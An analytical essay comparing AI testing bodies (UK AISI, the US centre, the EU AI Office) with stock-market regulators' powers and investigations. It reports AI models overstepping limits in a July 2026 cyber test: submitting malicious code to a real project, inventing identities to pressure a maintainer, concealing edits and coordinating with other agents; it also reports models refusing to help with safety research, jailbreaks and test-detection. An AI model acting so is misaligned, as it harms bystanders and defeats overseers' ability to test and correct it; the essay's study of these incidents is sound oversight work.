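In market surveillance, a missed offence usually does more harm than a false alert. A false alert takes an analyst 15 to 20 minutes, while an insider may make millions at other investors' expense. Publicly accusing an innocent trader is a much more harmful mistake, but regulators gather a lot more evidence before accusing anyone. They can also catch many of the offenders they first miss, because trading records survive for some years and offenders often reoffend.

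AI regulators will have far fewer alerts to investigate. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models in a year and one of them is dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would produce about two warnings a year, roughly half of them false. A small office could easily investigate that many, but each mistake could have serious consequences. A false alarm might keep a useful product off the market for months. A miss might let a terrorist group use a model to make a biological weapon, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

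Missing a dangerous model is probably worse than raising a false alarm where catastrophic harm is possible. Suppose delaying a safe model costs $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $100 billion. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 1%. But an official who followed that rule strictly could end up delaying mostly safe models, and few governments would put up with a regulator that kept doing so over a 1% risk.

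Market regulators have found a reasonable way around this problem by keeping their first response to an alert small. An AI office could do the same by following a worrying result with a longer test, then having a different team repeat it, and asking for a delay only if the evidence still looked bad. It would also have to run the longer test on some models whose results had raised no concern, because a model that fails at hacking in a short test may only have run out of tokens.

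## Does expertise matter without legal powers and guaranteed access?

A government tester who wants more time to examine a worrying model needs the developer to keep it available, and perhaps to postpone its release. British and American testers can only request this, but since August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to require it, at least for models on the European market. Stock-market regulators have had similar powers since the 1930s, and those powers are a good guide to what AI testers lack.

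### What market regulators can compel

The SEC adopted Rule 613, the legal basis of CAT, in 2012. It requires brokers and exchanges to report every order in American shares and options at each stage. A broker that receives an order reports codes for the customer and itself, the time to at least a thousandth of a second, and the terms, such as the price and the number of shares. If it passes the order to another firm, both report the transfer. Firms must also report changes, cancellations and trades. They must send most of this to the central database by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.

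Brokers have to report orders even when nobody suspects an offence. If the spoofer from the earlier example enters orders for 50,000 shares and cancels them, the broker must report this by the next morning, and the exchange reports its own record of the same events. A broker that left the orders out would be breaking the law, and the exchange's records would probably reveal the omission.

SEC examiners can also visit a broker and go through its books without suspecting it of wrongdoing, so they can check things that no trading report covers, such as whether the firm follows its own compliance manual. When the SEC opens a formal investigation, its staff can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify under oath. They can subpoena people the SEC doesn't regulate, such as a trader's bank or a friend who received a tip, and can obtain emails that prove intent. If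 someone refuses, the SEC can go to a federal judge, who can jail them for contempt.

The SEC had inspection and subpoena powers throughout the Madoff affair, but one of its teams drafted a letter asking for trading data and never sent it. Legal powers are of little use to officials who don't know what to ask for. The British and American AI testers often know exactly what to ask for but have no legal right to it.

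### What AI developers share by agreement

UK AISI and CAISI both get their information through voluntary agreements. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and staff can run them in classified settings with experts from other agencies.

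Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester learns that the safeguards worked that time but not whether the model could give the explanation without them. A criminal who got around the safeguards, or a spy who stole the weights, would be able to use any such capability.

Companies also share some internal information. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse. Testers will find a monitor's next weakness much faster when they can read why it let a request through. A regulator with a subpoena might struggle to get help this good, because a company that resents an investigation will provide only what it is asked for.

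Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides what to share and when. It can withhold the weights, the training records or its internal messages. It can deliver a model three days before release when a thorough test takes weeks, or end the agreement. No law required developers to give UK AISI early access, and in April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not given the access that the British government thought they had promised the previous November.

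A weak reporting duty can leave officials almost as dependent on companies as having no duty at all. California requires large developers to send the state's emergency office quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. As LawAI points out, a company has to summarise only the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing less. The law also doesn't authorise the office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report after an incident. LawAI wants the office to be able to compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish what it finds. It also wants developers to preserve evidence for five years. These changes would bring the office's powers much closer to the SEC's.

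### CAISSI in 2026

A body with good staff and no powers can run into serious trouble, as CAISI did in April, when the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to that company. In March, the Defense Department had formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Few people outside the leading developers have the experience to run a centre like CAISI, so losing candidates because the government has quarrelled with a former employer makes it harder to find a director.

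On 5 May, under its next director, Chris Fall, the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described them, without explanation.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. It gave the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The NSA shares the work with the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, but NIST, CAISI's parent body, need only be consulted, through the Secretary of Commerce, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

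Developers can choose whether to take part. The 30 days of early access is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the order. The order also rules out reading these provisions as requiring a licence to release a model.

Breaking Defense (2026) notes that nobody can opt out of the NSA's assessments. The agency can presumably test a released model by using it as any customer would, but it would need the developer's help to test an unreleased one. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, because the NSA's criteria for which models to request are secret. Brokers, by contrast, know whether Rule 613 applies to them, because the SEC published the rule in draft and revised it after public comments. The law firm adds that foreign developers' governments may object to their giving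 models to an American intelligence agency.

About a week after the order, reports emerged that the administration had told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The centre could still test models and brief officials.

That summer the centre also had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about AI. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline. The centre is part of that department, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including the chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. Fall received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it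 days before it went offline, but their results apparently made little difference. The centre also played only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In the Mythos case, the Commerce Department had the legal authority to restrict the models and used it, and it employed people who had tested them. But no rule required the officials who decided to consider the test results. A new law giving the department more authority could leave the same problem in place unless it also required a published technical finding, or at least a written one that Congress could see.

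Fall resigned after a few months. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed another outlet's report. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

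### The argument over White House control

The administration's main reason is coordination. A White House official said problems working with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. The Mythos affair supports this. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of the model, and Fall was not one of them. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday.

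There is also a reasonable case for secrecy. A detailed report on how well each model breaks into computers could help criminals choose one, and developers could train their next models on any test questions it revealed. The NSA also knows about real attacks that it can't discuss in public, and tests based on them should be more realistic.

An agency can keep the questions secret and still publish other work, though. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June to support the NSA's role and to ask that CAISSI keep publishing "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). The senator's best example was the centre's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models are free to download. CAISSI had publicly reported serious security flaws in the models so that American businesses could avoid them. A classified report would have reached few of those businesses.

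The administration has been secretive about the rules as well as the results. It finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). It later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Publishing the rules of a voluntary scheme would give hackers very little useful information.

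Supporters of the move to the White House also hope it will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials will politicise its decisions and tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But the White House has chosen to let AI companies regulate themselves, and evidence that they were doing so badly would embarrass the officials who now oversee CAISI's staff. If those officials did soften a finding, outsiders would have no published original to compare it with.

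The halt to publication probably harmed CAISSI more than the new reporting lines did. A centre that can't order a company to do anything can still tell Congress, customers and journalists what it found, and a developer that expects this has a reason to fix problems before they become public. Without publication, the centre's influence depends on whether the president's advisers want to listen. Moving staff closer to those advisers may help for a while, but later advisers may have no interest in what the staff find.

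### What the EU AI Office can demand

In the spring of 2026, the EU also depended on companies to offer access voluntarily. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, and Virkkunen told the European Parliament that from August companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to models on request, as Pisonero Hernández reported. That requirement took effect on 2 August.

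The legal powers belong to the European Commission, which uses them through the AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains them article by article:

| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, summaries of training data, test reports and other evidence of compliance | Requests to more than 30 providers, and to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents |
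| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Tell a provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

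The AI Office can test a model only to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. An alert from the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, can trigger a risk investigation. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

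Before ordering a company to change a model, the Office can open a formal dialogue with it. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour to avoid a formal finding against them. Settling this way could save years of litigation, but the Office would need staff who could tell whether the promised safeguard would work.

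A company can be fined for refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model. Article 101 sets the same maximum for this as for breaking the Act's other rules, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though Christoph gives a lower figure. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A well-funded developer with little revenue might decide that a fine was worth paying, so the power to keep its model off the market is the more serious threat.

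### How the EU has used its powers

So far the Office has asked questions. Its first requests, in August, covered how providers protect their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor what customers do (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Mätzler, the Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This could bring it evidence that a company has left out of its answers.

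The Commission's public language has been stronger. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models. Regnier also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced"; more accurately, the Commission can now enforce all of the Act's rules on these models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if those are not enough.

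Four months is too short a time to call this timid. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, within months of the law's main duties taking effect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, and the Commission took two years to issue its first fine against X, the first company it investigated. At that speed, a developer would replace a frontier model several times before the Commission reached a decision about it. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

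Politics could slow the Commission too. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Most of the developers the AI Office would want to investigate are American. If officials hesitate to use a legal power for fear of tariffs, that power is less effective, though companies can't be sure that officials will hesitate.

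According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about the incident in May, when its agents flooded the library of Ruby software. The Commission has announced no penalty for this apparent breach. It may have a good legal reason, since its power to fine began only in August and the Act's definition of a serious incident fits such cases badly.

The bigger legal doubt is whether the Act covers models that a developer hasn't released. The Act regulates products, and many of its duties depend on a company placing something on the EU market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as the question in the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second model, GPT-5.6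 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement is the more natural reason the EU's reporting duty applied, and that a proper report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in.

The Commission argues that the duties apply from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired. Some lawyers take a middle position. They think a company must follow the rules during development if it plans to sell the model in the EU, but that the Commission can enforce them only after release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus. The courts will probably have to settle the question.

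Withdrawing a model from the market may also be a poor response to an accident in a developer's own laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a company can say it has shut down the model and moved to another one. Pandit suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until the developer has fixed the underlying problem. That would do more to prevent the next break-in, but somebody at the AI Office would have to judge whether the fix was good enough.

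The voluntary system has one advantage over the European one. Developers have let CAISI and UK AISI test models before release, including some that CAISI said were still unreleased in May. In Europe, a company could argue in court that the AI Office has no right to see such models. An early warning would also be most useful for these models, because the developer can still change them before the public gets access.

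### UK AISI's influence without powers

UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISSI, but companies and ministers listen to it. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. The comparison may be a little unfair, since some of CAISSI's work is classified and developers choose what to put in these reports. But UK AISI is much larger and better funded, so it probably did find more.

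Technical expertise has changed what developers do. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the UK AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of them had led it to change its software or retrain its filters. That year CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Nobody had to order the company to do this, because its customers would have left if attackers had taken over their accounts.

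These cases are evidence that expertise alone can make models safer when the developer also wants the problem solved. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if the institute concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, because most of the published examples involve faults that a company could fix quickly and cheaply. In such a disagreement, the institute could only warn ministers and the public, and ministers would have no AI law they could use to stop the release.

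The institute's influence within government comes largely from its people. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and shares its findings with other regulators, some of which do have legal powers. Its experts can therefore influence decisions that others make, whereas CAISSI's experts could not influence the decisions about Mythos.

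That arrangement resembles what the Trump administration says it wants from bringing CAISSI's staff into the White House. The British institute has published awkward findings about the developers it depends on, despite being close to the head of government. But it could lose much of its influence if a new prime minister chose a different adviser, or if a minister decided that its reports were scaring off investment.

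Developers may also cooperate with UK AISI partly to avoid legislation. British governments have talked about AI legislation for years, and a company that refused a test would give ministers a reason to introduce it. Similarly, in 1981 the prospect of a full SEC surveillance system seems to have persuaded American stock exchanges to improve their own. If this motive explains some of the cooperation, the institute already benefits from the possibility of legal powers, and it might lose some of that help if developers stopped believing that Parliament would act.

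Britain and the EU could in principle make up for each other's weaknesses. The EU's AI Office can compel companies to provide information but has few people to test models, while UK AISI has testers but no such power. LawAI notes that the AI Act allows EU officials to share what they learn with American regulators, and the same provision covers other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. But the provision refers to "regulatory authorities", and UK AISI is not a regulator. Its lack of legal powers could therefore also keep it from seeing confidential evidence that the EU has compelled companies to provide.

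## Has the gap with industry narrowed or widened?

AI developers might still be pulling further ahead of British and European officials, even if those officials pooled everything they knew. The answer depends on what is measured, because a regulator can see more of an industry every year and still take months to explain what happened in it.

The capability gap has four separate measures. Visibility is the share of an industry's activity that the regulator can observe. Reconstruction time is how long the regulator needs to work out who did what in a particular event. Relative speed compares how fast the regulator acts, hires and buys with how fast the industry moves. The detection rate is the share of wrongdoing, or of dangerous behaviour by AI models, that the regulator finds. Market regulators have decades of experience to judge by, much of it from investigating crashes.

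### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down. At 2:32 p.m., an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its computer program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

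At 2:45:28 an automatic five-second pause on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall in futures. Many shares kept falling, because trading firms had switched off their programs until they understood what was happening. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

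The CFTC, which regulates futures, traced the big seller within days because the contracts had all traded on one exchange, whose records showed the account behind each trade. On 11 May the agency's chairman described the seller's trading to Congress.

The SEC had no such record for shares. A company's shares traded on about ten exchanges and in dozens of private venues, and no record linked a firm's orders across them. Staff had to collect records from each venue and combine them. They also couldn't rely on the public price feed for timing. For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more (ForexLive, 2010). Staff also interviewed traders, because order records couldn't show why a firm had stopped buying.

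The two agencies released a preliminary report after twelve days, according to the SEC (2010). FIA's *Special Report* (2010) noted that officials still had not identified the exact causes when they briefed their advisory committee on 24 May. The agencies finished the full report on 30 September, nearly five months after a crash that lasted less than half an hour.

Even then, the regulators missed Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. Their joint report does not mention him, although he traded in futures, the market with the better records. The CFTC pursued him after a tip from another trader, and British police arrested him in April 2015. American prosecutors said he had used a program to place and constantly adjust large sell orders that he never meant to fill, worth up to about $200 million on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud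 in 2016. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, partly because he switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall.

### Three other market investigations

The official reports on three other episodes allow a rough comparison:

| Episode | Main official report | Time taken | Best records available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 19 October 1987 | Presidential task force, January 1988 | Under 3 months | Separate records from each market |
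| Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | CFTC and SEC staff, September 2010 | Nearly 5 months | Account-level futures data, but no linked record for shares |
| Sudden falls of 24 August 2015 | SEC staff, December 2015 | About 4 months | MIDAS, which shows orders but not customers |
| GameStop, January 2021 | SEC staff, October 2021 | Over 8 months | An unfinished CAT |

In 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, and President Reagan appointed a task force under the banker Nicholas Brady. In 1988 the task force concluded that shares, options and futures had behaved as one market while different bodies watched each part. It recommended a system to record every trade, its time and the final customer in all the major markets. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) comes close for shares and options, and the self-regulatory organizations (SROs) completed it 36 years after that recommendation. It still leaves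 out futures, where the Flash Crash began.

On 24 August 2015 the Dow fell by almost 1,100 points within minutes of opening. Exchanges automatically halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, many of them funds whose prices had dropped far below the value of the shares they held. The SEC already had the exchanges' detailed feeds in its MIDAS system, so staff could start examining the orders without first requesting the data.

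The GameStop episode was a better test of what an audit trail adds. The video-game retailer's share price rose from under $20 to a close of almost $350 in January 2021, while small investors urged one another on through social media. SEC staff checked trading records and found that only a small part of the buying came from professional investors who had bet against the company and were trying to limit their losses, which had been a popular explanation for the rise. They also found that the number of accounts trading GameStop in a day had risen from under 10,000 to nearly 900,000. In 2010, they would have had to request those figures from brokers and add them up.

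The GameStop report nevertheless took the longest of the four. Part of that time must have gone to drafting and policy arguments, since staff used the report to raise questions about how brokers make money. The 1987 task force also had fewer markets and far fewer trades to analyse. Publication dates are therefore a poor guide to how quickly officials can analyse an event. A fairer measure would be how soon they could answer a particular question, such as who was selling, but the SEC does not publish that.

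### What has improved in markets

Regulators' ability to see market activity has improved the most. In 1980, SEC staff matched separate records by hand. They can now follow an order from a broker to an exchange and see the same customer's orders elsewhere, though they lost some of this visibility when the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) stopped holding customers' names.

Staff can probably reconstruct events faster too, at least in shares and options. The evidence for this is weaker, because no American market event as confusing as the Flash Crash has occurred since the Consolidated Audit Trail was completed. If another crash began in futures, the SEC and the CFTC would still have to combine their records.

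The SEC has become slower relative to the industry. Brokers report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) by the next morning, which was a great improvement on questionnaires, but trading programs now react within millionths of a second. The projects are also slow. The self-regulatory organizations took twelve years to complete CAT, and the cost of keeping up has risen with the volume of data.

Securities regulation has a partial way around this. After 2010, the SEC had the exchanges adopt rules that automatically pause trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast. The SEC doesn't try to stop a crash while it is happening, and nobody has to understand the cause before trading pauses. The pauses can add to the confusion, as some traders complained after the 1,278 halts in 2015, but they give people time to react.

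The detection rate seems to have risen for insider trading, if the academic estimates are right, but remains very low for the manipulation of closing prices. The Sarao case suggests why better records don't automatically raise the detection rate. His orders were in the exchange's data the whole time, but the official investigators were trying to explain a crash, not looking for a spoofer.

The SEC narrowed its gap with industry, but this took decades and relied on making the industry build much of the equipment. Its record counts partly against Hadfield and Clark, who think public bodies cannot keep pace with a fast-moving industry by themselves.

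### What UK AISI has found

Among AI oversight bodies, UK AISI has the longest public record of test results. Besides its work on American companies' models, it tests open models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 it reported that recent open models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use this lag to estimate how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, and developers have little reason to measure it impartially.

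The institute has also tested whether models would undermine AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models act as coding assistants inside an AI company and confirmed no cases of sabotage. However, two Claude models often refused to help with the research.

The institute's work on safeguards shows how hard the gap can be to measure. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. Finding one for biological misuse took them about ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

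That change is good news about the safeguards, and developers credit UK AISI in their own reports with finding some of the weaknesses they have since fixed. Its meaning for the capability gap is less clear. If the experts had needed a month, that could have meant either that the safeguards were excellent or that the testers had fallen behind the best criminals. In February 2026 the institute described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so its testers seem to have been keeping up then.

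### The July 2026 incident

The institute was less well prepared for what a model might do during a test. In late July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models 122 times in total and asked them to find a protected piece of data. It left them connected to the internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

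On the morning of 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model had researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one maintainer into accepting the code. When someone confronted it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. One agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

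UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A human reviewer had refused to approve the code, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute found no harm from the actions, but it admits that the margin was narrow in several cases.

The institute did well on reconstruction time. It published its first account on 4 August, a week after the alert, and a detailed investigation of the model's behaviour twelve weeks later. The equivalent reports on the Flash Crash took twelve days and nearly five months. But the institute had a big advantage because the test had run on its own systems and it held every log. The European Commission has to ask companies for their logs, and its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in has been much slower.

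A developer can hold the relevant logs and still miss an incident. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records for cases in which its models might have got onto the internet during hacking tests, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the company discovered about seven months later in a set of records it had overlooked. It came across those records in August while preparing material for METR.

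UK AISI was slower to detect its agents' unsanctioned behaviour than to investigate it. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and was caught by general network monitoring because the institute had no software monitoring the test itself. The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". An expert public body had thus fallen behind the models it was testing, on a decision that required no secret information from the developer.

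### What the October investigation found

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who work at the institute, asked why the model had attacked real people. Mythos 5 had called the people "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise, so the researchers tried giving it more evidence that the people were real.

Agents on long tasks work partly from summaries of what they have already done. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 facts at a time indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses from the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be acceptable.

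After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked when their own answers had condemned attacking.

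This is a problem for any oversight that relies on questioning a model about its conduct. If an official had interviewed Mythos 5, they might well have approved it.

The model often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers keep such files. All the bad arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported continuing the attack, so they suspect motivated reasoning, a bias towards whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

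To find out how common such attacks were, the team then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. The figure was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and no more than 1% for the other four. When Mythos 5 did not try, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. A more capable version with the same tendencies might overcome them.

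### The difficulty of testing safely

UK AISI's hacking tests no longer include open internet access by default, and testers must now justify any internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute is also adding software that can block an agent's actions during a test, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task.

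These precautions are clearly worth having, and a monitor that interrupts a test is much like an exchange's automatic pause. But a sealed test is easier for a model to recognise. In 89% of runs in the October simulations, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning correctly described the responses to its actions as fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of part of their analysis. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in a test of its behaviour in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Safer tests may therefore give less reliable results, and this will probably get worse as models become better at detecting simulations.

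A public body could limit the damage by letting models reach a small number of real websites through a filter that blocks posts and messages. That takes good engineers and constant attention. The institute also planned to have METR review the incident independently, which is sensible because the institute itself caused it.

### How fast the models are improving

METR publishes the best-known measure of AI's progress, the time horizon. It has skilled people complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Then it runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

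P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where *a* and *b* depend on the model. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time, which is e^(a/b). A model with a horizon of two hours does not necessarily work for two hours. It has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person that long.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). By November 2026 it was doubling every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in *m* months:

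| Delay | Growth if doubling every 7 months | Growth if doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10.1 times |

The time horizon will grow almost sixfold in the nine months an office takes to fill a post, and tenfold during a year-long purchase. If the best models could do 27-hour tasks when officials wrote the specification, they would be doing tasks of about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, when the supplier delivered. The calculation is not credible over the twelve years that CAT took, because forty doublings would multiply the horizon by a trillion.

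Delays matter less in hiring researchers than in writing tests. A good researcher who arrives after nine months can read about the new models in a week or two, but test questions written for last year's models may be too easy to be worth running.

### How far to trust the time horizon

The horizon's growth rate is more reliable than its exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

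The same multiple may also represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

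A bigger problem for the measure is that METR's main tasks, unlike much ordinary work, have answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated.

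If Naam is right about most work, regulators have more time than the table suggests. But they may not have that extra time for hacking, one of the dangers that worry governments most. Hacking is closer to METR's tasks than to office work, because a program that breaks into a computer gets immediate proof of success. According to UK AISI, the length of hacking task that models can complete has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up.

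### Regulators can use AI too

The best argument against pessimism is that governments can buy the same technology. The SEC could never have hired a trading firm's best programmers by the hour, but an AI office can use a new model on the day of its release, without recruiting anyone or paying a $500,000 salary, and run hundreds of copies at once. Much of oversight is reading records, checking calculations and rerunning tests, which suits current models well. If AI makes developers more productive, it could make regulators more productive too.

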